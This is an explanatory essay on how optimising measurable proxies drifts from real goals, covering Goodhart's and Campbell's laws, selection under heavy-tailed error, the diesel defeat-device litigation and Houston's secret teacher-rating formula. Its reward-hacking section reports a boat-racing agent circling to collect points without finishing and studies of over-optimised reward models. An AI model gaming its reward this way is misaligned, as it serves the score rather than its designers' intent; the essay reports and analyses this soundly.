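# How automated systems drift from their goals when they optimise proxies under secret rules and disputed incentives

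## What proxies, secrecy and disputed incentives do to a control system

A control system keeps a quantity near a target by repeatedly measuring it, comparing the reading with the target, and acting to close the gap. With a household thermostat, a sensor reads the air temperature, a switch compares the reading with the dial setting, and the boiler runs until the two agree. Much larger systems have the same structure. An education ministry may score its schools every year and close the worst, and a website may predict which items people will click and reorder its pages to get more clicks.

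None of these systems measures what its owner cares about. A thermostat's owner wants the people in the house to be comfortable, but the sensor measures only the air temperature at one spot on a wall. Comfort is the goal, the outcome the system exists to bring about. The reading is a proxy, a measurable quantity the system uses in place of the goal. The two usually move together, but if someone puts a lamp under the sensor, the boiler shuts off and the bedrooms go cold while the reading stays on target. The loop cannot correct this fault because it only compares the proxy with the target, and those still agree. Proxy drift occurs when the gap between proxy and goal widens because someone or something keeps pushing the proxy. Whatever does the pushing is the optimiser, which can be a person, an organisation or a learning algorithm.

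Suppose a city requires rented flats to stay at 18 degrees and accepts the thermostat's log as proof. The city is the decision-maker, the body that designs, buys or runs the system, and the landlord is a decision-subject, someone the system judges. The landlord also pays for the fuel, so he mounts the sensor above a radiator and locks a cover over it. This is gaming, which means deliberately raising the proxy without serving the goal. The tenants feel the cold but cannot read the log, so they cannot show that it is wrong. Being unable to inspect the rule or check its output is called opacity, and here it affects the tenants in particular, since the landlord can see everything. The tenants gain from warmth, the landlord from a small fuel bill, and the housing office perhaps from a low count of violations. Their incentives are disputed if they also disagree about which of these outcomes should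 count, and a better sensor will not settle that disagreement.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the problem came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and began to use the money supply as a more manageable target. Each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. Commenting on this at a conference in Sydney that year, Charles Goodhart, a Bank of England economist, said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

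Goodhart later called his law a humorous, throwaway line based on only limited observation, in an account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). He used the same phrase in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, quotes his reasoning that past statistical relationships depended on the policy of the time, so nobody can rely on them once the policy changes. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

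The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar conclusion while studying how to tell whether social programmes have their intended effects. His law, in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), is that the more "any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", the more it will attract corruption and "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". For example, school test scores indicate achievement well enough under normal teaching, but when teachers aim to raise the scores, the scores become a worse measure of achievement and the teaching suffers.

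Campbell's law makes a larger claim than Goodhart's, though people often treat the two as one. Goodhart observed that the money measure stopped tracking what the banks wanted to control. Under Campbell's law, the measure also harms the thing it measures. Goodhart's later account adds that authorities want to show they have met the targets they set, so they may ignore the people they regulate manipulating the figures.

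### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimising a proxy can break its link to the goal.

Selection on noise, known as regressional Goodhart, requires only an imperfect proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but choosing the tallest candidates also selects for whatever else made them tall, and passes over better players.

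Another failure, called extremal, occurs at extreme values, because a relationship that holds over the ordinary range may not hold far outside it. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, stood 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. A line fitted to the height and skill of ordinary basketball players would have wrongly predicted that he was the best player in history.

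In the causal case, somebody intervenes on the proxy, but the goal does not change as expected. Steele gives the example of a government that notices births rise after sales of wedding rings, and restricts ring sales to slow population growth. The correlation is real, but people can marry without a ring and have children without marrying, so the policy reduces ring sales and has little effect on births.

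Adversarial response requires a second party with its own aims. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it, which increased the number of live cobras as well as the count of dead ones.

The mechanisms have different triggers. Noise and extreme values can cause failures even if the decision-maker only chooses among existing options. A causal failure requires the decision-maker to change something in the world, and an adversarial one requires somebody else to react. Several mechanisms usually operate together, as Manheim and Garrabrant stress. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category, and that the original law does not seem to be about noise. The second objection is historically fair, because Goodhart described a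 change in behaviour under a new policy. Noise still belongs on the list because it is present wherever proxy and goal differ at all, and it is the only mechanism with a simple exact formula.

### The noise case in full

Write the proxy as U = V + E, where V is the goal value and E is the error. Let V and E be independent normal variables (bell curves) with mean zero. When two variables are jointly normal, the expected value of one, given the other, lies on a straight line. The slope of that line is their covariance divided by the variance of the variable one can observe. Here that variable is U. Its covariance with V is simply var(V), because E is independent of V, and its variance is var(V) + var(E). So:

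expected V at score u = u · var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a slightly more general version that allows means other than zero. If the variances are equal, the slope is one half, so a score of 4 predicts a goal value of 2, and the other 2 is error. With both variances set to 1, only about one option in 430 scores as high as 4, so an optimiser has to search hard to find one.

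A decision-maker who expected 4 will be disappointed but has still chosen well, because no lower score predicts a higher goal value. Anyone who knows the two variances can also correct the forecast by multiplying the score by the slope. This is why *Embedded Agency* rates noise as the easiest of the four mechanisms to overcome.

The problem gets worse when the error depends on the goal. If c is the covariance between V and E, the slope is (var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(E) + 2c). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that harder selection keeps raising the goal in this setting if the goal varies more than the error. Otherwise, the slope can be negative. For example, if var(V) = 1, var(E) = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, so a score of 4 predicts a goal value of −1. Gaming can produce this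 pattern if the people with the lowest goal values work hardest to inflate their scores.

### When the errors have heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are easier to tolerate because very large ones almost never occur. For many real quantities, such as personal wealth or the size of cities, extreme values are rare but much more common than a normal distribution would imply. A distribution has a heavy tail when the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function as x grows.

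Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the error has a heavy tail, the goal has a sufficiently lighter one, and the two are independent, raising the score an option must reach eventually brings the expected goal value of the surviving options back down to the average for all options. This happens because an extremely high score usually comes from one extreme value, which in this case is nearly always the error. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, raising the required score increases the expected goal value without limit.

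The path to that end point can be worse than the end point. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) take a goal value spread evenly between 0 and 1 and add a power-law error (a common heavy-tailed distribution) to get the score. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal value first rises, then drops sharply, and settles where it would be with no selection. During the drop, a higher score among the top options predicts a lower goal value. An option with a poor goal value needs a large error to reach the cutoff, and large power-law errors tend to exceed the size needed by an amount proportional to it, so the poor options that get through end up scoring above the good ones.

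El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on selectivity from this. If proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9 across all options, picking anything narrower than the top 49% may be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and picking the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Their equivalent limit for normal errors is far looser, at roughly the top one in fifty billion for a correlation of 0.99. The limit depends on how the tails of the goal and the error compare. If the goal has the heavier tail, the proxy stays excellent at the top of the range.

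All this assumes that error and goal are independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case without that assumption, in which the error's tail is heaviest where the goal value is worst. In that case, the expected goal value falls without limit as selection gets stricter. They also run a small simulation of a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift toward whatever the user has already seen. The proxy and the goal use the same satisfaction formula, except that the proxy understates how easily the user's tastes shift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the two correlate at 0.8. The version with the best proxy score, 61,099, has a goal value of 986, while the best available goal value was 56,539. The simulation shows that a small mistake in the proxy can be enough to select a version far worse than the best available, though it isn't evidence about real platforms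 and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer it as such.

### Reward misspecification and reward hacking

Machine learning has its own terms for these failures. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. The reward is a proxy for what the designers want, and reward misspecification is a mismatch between the two. Reward hacking occurs when the program scores well on the reward but fails to do what the designers intended. Misspecification is present before training starts, and a weak learner may never expose it.

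In the stock example, described in 2016 by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, a program learned to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program steered the boat in circles, hit the same few targets each time they reappeared, and got a high score without finishing the race. A program can do this without any intent to deceive, which is the main difference from gaming by people.

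Chatbot designers cannot write the reward as a formula, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Kwa and colleagues attribute the errors in such models to insufficient data and human biases, among other causes. They tested whether these errors have heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly normal on 16,000 passages of machine-written text, but its scores on random strings were ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about two modest models but is little evidence about later ones. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that error and goal are not independent in practice, as their good-news theorem requires them to be. Noise alone is certainly not a full explanation, since Gao and colleagues found that optimising hard against a reward model first raises and then lowers the quality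 it stands for, and the formula for independent normal errors does not allow that fall.

### Paying for the task one can measure

A proxy can be perfectly accurate about what it measures and still do harm by leaving something out. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In economics, an agent is a party who acts to serve the goal of another party, the principal, and knows more about the work than the principal does. In their model, the agent has two tasks, and the principal can measure only one.

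Suppose the agent finds both tasks equally tiring and will do a fair day's work for a flat salary. The agent then doesn't mind how the day is divided, and divides it as the principal asks. If the principal adds a bonus for the measured task, each hour moved there from the unmeasured task raises the agent's pay without requiring more effort, so the agent spends the whole day on the measured task. When the principal needs both tasks done, the best bonus is therefore zero. Older theory explained weak incentives by the noise in performance measures, which makes the agent's pay risky. Here a flat salary is best even if the measure is exact and the agent is indifferent to risk.

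Their best-known illustration is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected to crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. The result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. If work on one makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task improves both. If they compete, the principal can still keep the bonus and, for example, find some measure of the neglected task or give the two tasks to different people. A similar problem arises for a learning algorithm when the things its designers care about draw on one limited resource and the reward covers only some of them.

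### Who is kept from seeing

Opacity has at least three sources, and each shuts out different people.

Commercial secrecy arises when a supplier treats its formula as a trade secret. The public body that buys the system often cannot see the formula because it signed a contract agreeing not to, and the people the system makes decisions about see a score at most. This secrecy can also extend to research about a system. In a footnote that gives only their own account, El-Mhamdi and Hoang say their paper stalled while one of them worked at Google, because it named YouTube among the platforms that optimise for engagement.

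Under official secrecy, a public body's staff know its rule but do not disclose it. A familiar example is a tax authority that does not publish how it picks returns for audit. The usual defence is that people who know a rule will game it, a claim that economists have tested in a field experiment.

Technical complexity can make a system opaque even when nobody hides anything. The engineer who built a trained model can print out all the millions of numbers inside it and still be unable to explain why one applicant scored higher than another. A court order or a disclosure law can reveal a trade secret or an official rule, but it does much less to make a complex model understandable.

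People who can see the rule may still be unable to check the output, as when a student knows an exam's marking scheme but never sees the marked script. Of the four mechanisms, secrecy can plausibly hold back only adversarial response, because people cannot aim at a target they do not know. It does nothing about noise, extreme values or broken causal links, and it excludes outsiders who might have noticed them.

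### Questions to ask of any case

Six questions help distinguish one case of proxy drift from another. What was the proxy, and what goal did it stand for? Who optimised it? Who could not see the rule or check the output? Who gained while the proxy rose? How did anyone find the drift? Did the remedy work, or did it replace the old proxy with a new one? Somebody usually has to measure the goal in another way to find the drift, because the system's own readings will rarely show it, just as the thermostat's log doesn't show that the bedroom is cold.

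## Diesel engines tuned to a laboratory emissions test

Under European law, regulators used to judge a diesel car's pollution almost entirely by a laboratory test. The goal was cleaner air, and the proxy was the amount of pollutants the car emitted while following a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. Carmakers knew the pattern in advance, and few people outside the companies had access to the engine's control settings.

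The dispute is about nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that are dangerous to health, especially in towns, and help form ozone and fine particles.

### What the engine controller trades off

NOx forms when nitrogen and oxygen from the air react in the heat and pressure of the cylinder. Hotter combustion with plenty of oxygen produces less soot and carbon monoxide because it burns the fuel more completely, but it also produces more NOx. In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (2026), the main English judgment on these cars, Lady Justice Cockerill describes the technologies that carmakers used to reduce NOx.

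Exhaust gas recirculation sends some of the exhaust back into the cylinders through a valve. Exhaust contains little oxygen, so the fuel burns at a lower temperature and less NOx forms. The fuel also burns less efficiently, so the car uses more of it and makes more soot. Soot and sticky deposits can jam the valve or clog the exhaust gas cooler, and the soot filter has to burn itself clean more often, which uses more fuel.

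Carmakers can also remove NOx after it has left the engine. A lean NOx trap stores the gas on a catalyst for 30 seconds to a few minutes. The engine then uses extra fuel for a few seconds to turn the gas into harmless nitrogen, and over time the extra fuel dilutes the engine oil. Selective catalytic reduction injects a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the hot exhaust. It can convert more than 90% of the NOx, but it uses up the AdBlue, and manufacturers did not want customers to have to refill the tank between services. Injecting too much AdBlue also lets toxic ammonia escape from the tailpipe.

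A computer, the engine control unit, sets the position of the valve, the timing of the trap's cleaning and the dose of AdBlue. Its software defines the calculations, and its calibration supplies tens of thousands of numbers, such as the air temperature below which the car recirculates less exhaust. A diesel car therefore has no single level of NOx emissions, because the level depends on many separate choices about when to protect the engine, save fuel or clean the exhaust. Outsiders can't easily judge those choices. For example, a setting that reduces recirculation on cold days may prevent damage or may just save fuel, and they can't tell which from a tailpipe measurement.

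### Why the law relied on a laboratory cycle

Under EU type approval, a manufacturer submits a new model to one member state's authority, whose approval opens the whole EU market. The test must therefore give the same result everywhere, but weather, traffic and driving style make road results hard to compare. For this reason, the Euro 3 and Euro 4 emissions standards, which applied to new models from 2000 and 2005, used a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. The Euro 5 and Euro 6 cars in the English litigation also had to pass it.

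The rules deemed a manufacturer to have limited emissions effectively once the model met the type-approval requirements. The law therefore treated meeting the proxy as achieving the goal, not just as evidence of it.

Legislators knew about the weakness. Cockerill quotes a report, written before the new test became law, in which a European Parliament committee pointed out that cars started the test at 20 to 22°C. Most trips in towns were under 3 km, so engines often did not reach the temperatures of the test. At −7°C some emissions, mainly carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel, were 10 to 20 times as high. The committee wrote that manufacturers would "of course design their vehicles to meet the test cycle".

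Bernd Lange, Parliament's lead member on the proposal, put forward a ban on "defeat devices". The version that became law closely followed an American rule. Lange later recalled that truck makers in the United States had used software in the early 1990s to recognise the official test.

### The gap between laboratory and road

Volkswagen's software recognised the official test and ran the emissions controls differently on the road. Daniel Carder and his colleagues at West Virginia University tested the company's cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, and gave their findings to American regulators in 2014. According to Scientific American's *What's Behind VW's Downfall and Secretive Emissions Deals*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the NOx that US law allowed. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators refused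 to certify its 2016 models unless it gave an explanation. This was a clear adversarial response, and it was discovered because researchers outside the approval system measured the same cars in another way.

Volkswagen said the software was in 11 million vehicles worldwide. By 2020 it had paid more than €30 billion in fines, recall costs and settlements, according to NewsChain's *VW refused permission to appeal against High Court ‘defeat devices’ ruling*. A court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud in 2025, but their appeals are pending. The last large criminal trial has begun there, and hearings are planned until December 2028, according to cash.ch's *Abschliessender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*.

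Large gaps also appeared in cars from other makers. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) tested two diesel Mercedes C-Class cars, a C180 and a C200, under varied conditions to find out when their emissions controls weakened. Both cars showed signs of settings that cut emissions control once conditions moved away from those of the official test. Exhaust recirculation and AdBlue treatment became less effective around an outside temperature of 12°C. Other changes seemed to depend on engine temperature, or on the time elapsed, distance driven or AdBlue used since the engine started. The effects added up, and in the worst combination NOx reached 20 times the type-approval limit.

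Both multiples are maximums, so neither describes an average journey. The ICCT study covers only two cars, and its researchers are right to write of "potential" defeat devices, because testing from outside can show when a car's emissions controls weaken but not why an engineer chose that setting.

### Who gained and who could see the settings

Strict NOx control raises fuel consumption, which buyers dislike. It also raises carbon dioxide emissions, for which the EU set each manufacturer a separate target, averaged over its new cars. Some carmakers chose NOx traps partly because they were cheaper to install than AdBlue systems. Lawyers for the car owners allege that manufacturers turned the controls down on the road because they feared that poorer fuel economy and performance would hurt sales.

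Buyers gained from the same settings through lower fuel bills and fewer refills, at least until they had reason to think they had overpaid for the car. One country's approval authority decides for the whole EU, so much of the pollution from a lenient decision falls on people in other countries, while a strict decision may hurt a manufacturer at home. Residents near busy roads breathe the exhaust but have no part in the sale. A study for the campaign group ClientEarth linked the extra emissions from illegal devices to about 16,000 premature deaths and £96 billion in costs in the UK between 2009 and 2024, as Solicitors Journal reported in *Campaign groups join Dieselgate legal fight*. The estimate came out before the courts had decided which devices were illegal, so it does not measure the harm from only those devices that a court has since condemned.

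Residents and buyers could read the test rules but not how manufacturers had calibrated their engines. In the United States, manufacturers negotiate secretly with regulators over when a car may ease its emissions controls. Carder told Scientific American that a company which wins permission its competitor did not get has "a leg up", and so doesn't want rivals to learn its settings. He also suggested telling carmakers more about the test conditions, because many breaches are oversights. Carmakers in Europe already knew those conditions, and their cars still emitted more on the road than in the test.

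Carmakers also kept the parameters and values of their emissions controls secret in the English litigation, by blacking them out in the pleadings, the documents that set out each side's case. Their lawyers said that competitors could profit from the information, and proposed a traffic-light system that would keep the most sensitive documents out of open court. The owners asked for the full text, supported by ClientEarth and Mums for Lungs, a clean-air campaign group. Mr Justice Constable ruled for the owners in 2025, as the law firm Duane Morris describes in *English Court Gives Green Light For Public To Access Unredacted Pleadings* (2025). He found no evidence that the old settings mattered to newer engines, and noted that anyone could already download the firmware of many of the cars. He held that the public interest would prevail even if the values were highly sensitive, because the allegations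 of serious misconduct were credible on their face and people could not follow the trial without the numbers.

A similar dispute over official files continues in Germany, where the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe has asked the country's approval authority for its recall and clearance decisions on more than 120 models. The group says that in November 2026 a court in Schleswig dismissed a lawsuit Mercedes had brought to stop the disclosure.

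### The judgment of 10 July 2026

The English case combined about 1.6 million claims against most of the large carmakers. The High Court tried the main legal questions on 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. The owners alleged that these cars contained about 40 defeat devices, none of them Volkswagen's, and said that only around seven recognised the test. They described the rest as settings that in practice made the emissions controls work well in the test and less well outside it.

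The EU regulation defines a defeat device as an element of design that senses something, such as temperature or speed, "for the purpose of" adjusting part of the emissions controls, and that makes those controls less effective in conditions reasonably expected in normal use. Almost every modern engine function senses one thing and adjusts another. The parties disagreed about what the word "purpose" adds to the definition.

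The owners looked mainly at effects. They argued that the controls should work more or less as they do in the test at any temperature from −15 to 40°C, unless the car was starting up or both the engine and the safety of the vehicle were at risk. Cockerill pointed out that, on this view, a function that briefly reduced exhaust recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point at −10°C would be illegal, and so would nearly every Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesel. At the opposite extreme, some manufacturers argued that they had very wide discretion to trade off NOx against carbon dioxide and other factors. She thought this came close to giving them "carte blanche" as long as the car passed the test.

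The High Court judge decided that a defeat device must sense the test, or the boundary of its conditions, and must operate with the purpose of making the emissions controls work better when it does. The official summary of *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) calls this purpose an intention but also says that the court assesses it objectively, so a judge can infer it from how the device works. It was not enough for the owners to show that a setting weakened the controls outside the test.

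Without a requirement of purpose, the ban on defeat devices could have become a general duty to perform equally well everywhere, which the legislators had not written. Both sides accepted that the law did not oblige these cars to meet the test's limits outside the test, so a gap between laboratory and road emissions could not be unlawful in itself. The ban's history also fits the requirement, since Lange had proposed the ban to stop manufacturers from recognising the test.

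Two allegations succeeded, and they affected three of the 20 vehicles. The first concerned a coolant-temperature function in one Mercedes model. According to a later ruling in the same litigation, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Constable, 2026), the function operated under test conditions and used a timer that could run slightly longer than the test. Mercedes's engineering expert had no credible explanation for this, and the company had removed the function in a software update in December 2015. The law firm Leigh Day, in *Lawyers representing 1.6 million vehicle owners are considering whether to seek permission* (2026), adds that the judge was not persuaded that the function changed NOx emissions in practice in the sample car.

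The other device split the fuel injection in some Peugeot-Citroën Euro 5 cars. Cockerill accepted that its primary purpose was to reduce noise and soot, but still found it to be a defeat device because it gave its best results in the official test and hardly ever operated on the road. In the road tests it ran for only one second. A manufacturer can therefore fail the purpose test even if it had a legitimate engineering reason for the device.

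### What the broader reading would have changed

Cockerill expected an appeal, so she also worked out the result under a broader definition of "defeat device". According to the High Court's summary, most allegations would still have failed, but more devices would have met the definition, including some in cars from every lead manufacturer.

Each side's lawyers describe the ruling differently. Leigh Day, which represents owners, says that a majority of the sample cars would have contained an unlawful device. The owners count 12 of the 20. Brick Court Chambers' *Judgment handed down in Diesel Emissions litigation* (2026), from the barristers who represented Mercedes, stresses that nine of the ten groups of allegations against the company would have failed anyway. Both statements can be true because one successful allegation is enough to make a car unlawful. Constable's ruling lists one successful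 allegation out of ten against Mercedes, three of six against Peugeot-Citroën, and four of eight each against Renault and Nissan. It lists none against Ford, which does not match the official summary.

Many allegations would have failed under the broader definition because the devices operated only outside "normal" driving. Cockerill limited normal driving to conditions that drivers commonly and regularly meet. She set these at 3 to 30°C, altitudes up to about 600 metres, and no more than 95% of the engine's range of torque and speed. In other cases the owners had not proved that the device made the controls less effective.

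Proof was difficult even with full access to the previously secret calibration data. The parties restored the original software and tested the cars in the laboratory and on the road, and the experts wrote more than 10,000 pages. The court still found no entirely satisfactory way to isolate the effect of a single setting on NOx.

### The EU court's reading

The EU Court of Justice has taken a broader view. In *GSMB Invest* (2022), it considered software that kept a car within the emissions limits only between 15 and 33°C and below 1,000 metres. The court ruled that the software was a defeat device because Europeans often drive in colder weather or at higher altitudes. The ruling did not depend on whether the software could recognise a test.

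English courts no longer have to follow EU rulings made after Brexit, although they will almost always follow one that rests on an earlier binding decision. Cockerill declined to follow *GSMB Invest* because she concluded that it started from a factual error by the court that referred the case and that its legal reasoning was flawed, as the law firm Clifford Chance explains in *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation*.

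An advantage of the English rule is that engineers can apply it. Every engine has to adjust to cold, heat and load, and a car designed for a known test will usually do best in that test. Checking whether the device responds to the test separates deception from ordinary compromise. The rule also avoids punishing manufacturers retroactively for missing a road standard that the law never set.

The best argument for the EU's rule is that residents breathe the same exhaust whatever the engineer intended. A manufacturer that knows the test begins above 20°C can let its emissions controls weaken at 12°C without using software that recognises the test, and the gap between test and road emissions will look much the same as if it had cheated. Mr Justice Waksman, who ruled against Volkswagen in 2020, objected that its software, which did recognise the test, made it impossible for the test to approximate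 normal driving. Controls that work fully only in a narrow temperature range can cause much of the same damage.

The English court has banned one form of gaming but left much proxy drift lawful. That seems a defensible reading of a badly drafted definition, although it gives residents little protection. The judgment concerned models from 2012 to 2017, and new models in Britain must also pass a road test. Martyn Day of Leigh Day therefore goes too far when he warns that Britain, if its courts follow the ruling, will be almost alone in Europe in letting carmakers produce and market cars with these devices.

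### Appeals and damages

The owners did win the right to claim damages if their car contains a prohibited device, but Cockerill rejected the argument that the device automatically breaches the contract of sale. The judgment binds all parties in the litigation, including carmakers whose vehicles were not in the sample.

She later refused the owners permission to appeal (Reuters, *Un tribunal britannique refuse d'autoriser l'appel*), so they have to ask the Court of Appeal directly. They argue that her definition is too narrow and conflicts with EU case law (Solicitors Journal, *Lawyers aim to appeal Dieselgate ruling*, 2026). The carmakers have asked for more than £120 million in interim legal costs (Law360, *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*).

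The court had also listed a damages trial for 26 October 2026. The owners wanted to postpone it until after an appeal, but Constable ruled in August that it should go ahead against Mercedes alone, with three sample owners. He thought a ruling on how to calculate losses might help settle the rest of the litigation.

One of the three, Mr Fernandes, paid £20,746 for his car. His lawyers value the car he should have received at £22,096 and the one he got at about £13,956, so he claims £8,140. They reached the lower value by averaging three outcomes that they treat as equally likely: a repair makes the car legal but perhaps worse to drive, the car stays on the road with higher emissions and a risk of extra charges, or the authorities ban it and it loses most of its value. More than half of the claim depends on the possibility of a ban. Mercedes wants the court to use actual market prices instead,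 though neither method counts harm to people who breathed the exhaust. Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports that the company has told a London court that buyers suffered no loss and that it owes them nothing.

### Testing on the road

Since 2017, EU type approval has included a road test, Real Driving Emissions. The car carries measuring equipment on public roads, where the temperature, traffic and driving vary, so good results in one narrow set of laboratory conditions are no longer enough.

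Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency checks vehicles against this standard after they go on sale. Its 2025 programme, which Primary Ignition describes in *DVSA tests 18 vehicles against Euro 6 and Euro 5* (2026), covered 18 cars, vans and motorcycles. The agency chose them mainly by UK sales and got them from dealers and hire fleets, so manufacturers could not prepare them. Each car or van had a laboratory test and a drive of one and a half to two hours on town, country and motorway roads. Testers then ran the road test twice in a row in a laboratory at 0°C.

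The agency found no compliance concerns with the six models that Primary Ignition names. This is encouraging compared with the ICCT's results for older Mercedes cars, but it's weak evidence of how much the road test has reduced NOx. The models differ from those the ICCT tested, and the article does not identify which of them were diesels or give results for the other twelve vehicles. A proper comparison would measure similar diesels from before and after 2017 on the same routes.

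The road test is still a proxy with known weaknesses. Below 3°C, the agency divides the result by 1.6 before comparing it with the emissions limit, so a car can emit up to 60% more than the limit and still pass. The first few kilometres make up only a small part of a drive of an hour and a half or more, so the test gives little weight to the short trips from a cold start that worried the European Parliament in the 1990s. Testers also replace the car's fuel with a standard laboratory fuel.

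The new rules also do nothing about cars already sold under the old ones. Mums for Lungs pointed out in *The diesel judgment* (2026) that owners of the cars in the English case may keep driving them, even if they receive compensation.

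## Houston's secret formula for rating teachers

Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers by how much their pupils' test scores rose. The district's goal was an effective teacher in every classroom, and its proxy was a number from the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), which the software company SAS developed and ran. SAS hid the formula even from the district, which used the results to dismiss teachers. The carmakers, by contrast, knew the engine settings they hid from outsiders.

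### From a pupil's test to a teacher's rating

Raw test scores are a poor measure of teaching because some pupils start the year far ahead of others. A value-added model is meant to correct for this by comparing each pupil's score with a predicted score.

The model first predicts a pupil's score from earlier tests. In the version SAS describes for Utah, a pupil meets the prediction by making as much progress as pupils with the same testing history and an average experience in the state. The model then subtracts the predicted score from the actual one, so a pupil predicted to score 70 who scores 74 contributes +4. The average of these differences across all of a teacher's pupils is the estimate of what the teacher added. Anything else the prediction missed, such as a new tutor or a long illness, therefore also counts for or against the teacher.

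The last calculation divides the estimate by its standard error, which measures how far chance alone might have moved it:

Teacher Gain Index = estimate / standard error

The district sorted the index into five bands, which appear in the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas.

| Rating | Teacher Gain Index |
|---|---|
| Well above | 2 or more |
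| Above | 1 to just under 2 |
| No detectable difference | −1 to just under 1 |
| Below | −2 to just under −1 |
| Well below | Less than −2 |

Suppose three teachers each have pupils who score 3 points below prediction on average, and the differences for individual pupils have a standard deviation of 12 points. In the simplest case, the standard error is 12 divided by the square root of the number of pupils. The first teacher has 9 pupils, so her standard error is 4, her index is −0.75 and her rating is "no detectable difference". The second has 36 pupils, so her standard error is 2, her index is −1.5 and her rating is "below". The third has 100 pupils across several classes, so her standard error is 1.2, her index is −2.5 and her rating is "well below". SAS's calculation is more elaborate, but a standard error always depends on the sample's size and variability, as the Florida Department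 of Education notes in its rules on value-added scores.

The index therefore measures how confident one can be that a teacher differs from average, not how large the difference is. In this example, the teacher with 100 pupils drops into the lowest band if her pupils fall more than 2.4 points short, but the teacher with 9 pupils does so only if they fall more than 8 points short. This protects teachers of small classes from a verdict based on very little evidence, but it is a strange way to rank teaching.

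Chance also puts some ordinary teachers in the bottom bands. If the errors are normally distributed, an exactly average teacher has about a 16% chance of an index below −1 and a 2.3% chance of one below −2. Among 5,000 such teachers, more than 100 would fall in the lowest band every year.

### How the district used the scores

Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014, and 30% in 2014–15. In 2012 the district also made low value-added growth a reason for not renewing a contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of its "ineffective" teachers. The school board set the cutoff for "ineffective" at a value-added score of −2.00. It also judged principals on whether the district removed enough of these teachers. In three school years, 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of them left, far below the 85% the goal implied.

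Nobody outside the district knows how many teachers lost their jobs because of their value-added scores. Amrein-Beardsley and Collins (2012) report in *The SAS Education Value-Added Assessment System* that the district did not renew 221 contracts in spring 2011. A union official told them that more than 100 of the nonrenewal letters cited value-added results, but the district did not answer their request for the number. When Courthouse News later asked how many teachers the district had fired while it used EVAAS, a spokeswoman told it to file a public-information request.

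Classroom observations could have been a separate check on the EVAAS scores, but the teachers alleged that the district made supervisors align their ratings with those scores. The district denied having such a policy, and the court found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question open. If the teachers were right, the district had undermined its only other measure of teaching, much as Campbell's law would predict.

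### Who could see the calculation

SAS published a white paper on its general statistical models. But it treated the source code and other details of the method as trade secrets, and neither the district nor the teachers could get them.

According to Amrein-Beardsley and Collins, the district paid SAS about $500,000 a year. It received finished scores and did not check them or hire anyone else to do so. Teachers got a general explanation of the method, a list of the pupils linked to them and the share of each pupil's instruction that the model credited to them, but they couldn't see all the test scores used in the comparison. In one survey, 55% of teachers received their reports in the summer or autumn, too late to be useful because the pupils had left.

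The district conceded that no teacher could reproduce a score. Jesse Rothstein, an economist and expert witness for the teachers, could not reproduce the scores either, even though he had far more access to the computer code than a teacher would.

Checking one score was especially hard because each teacher's score depends on the results of other teachers' pupils. If someone enters one class's results 20 points too high, the average used for comparison rises slightly and every other teacher's score falls slightly. Correcting the mistake changes their scores again. The district told teachers it could not recalculate one score alone, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change everyone's report.

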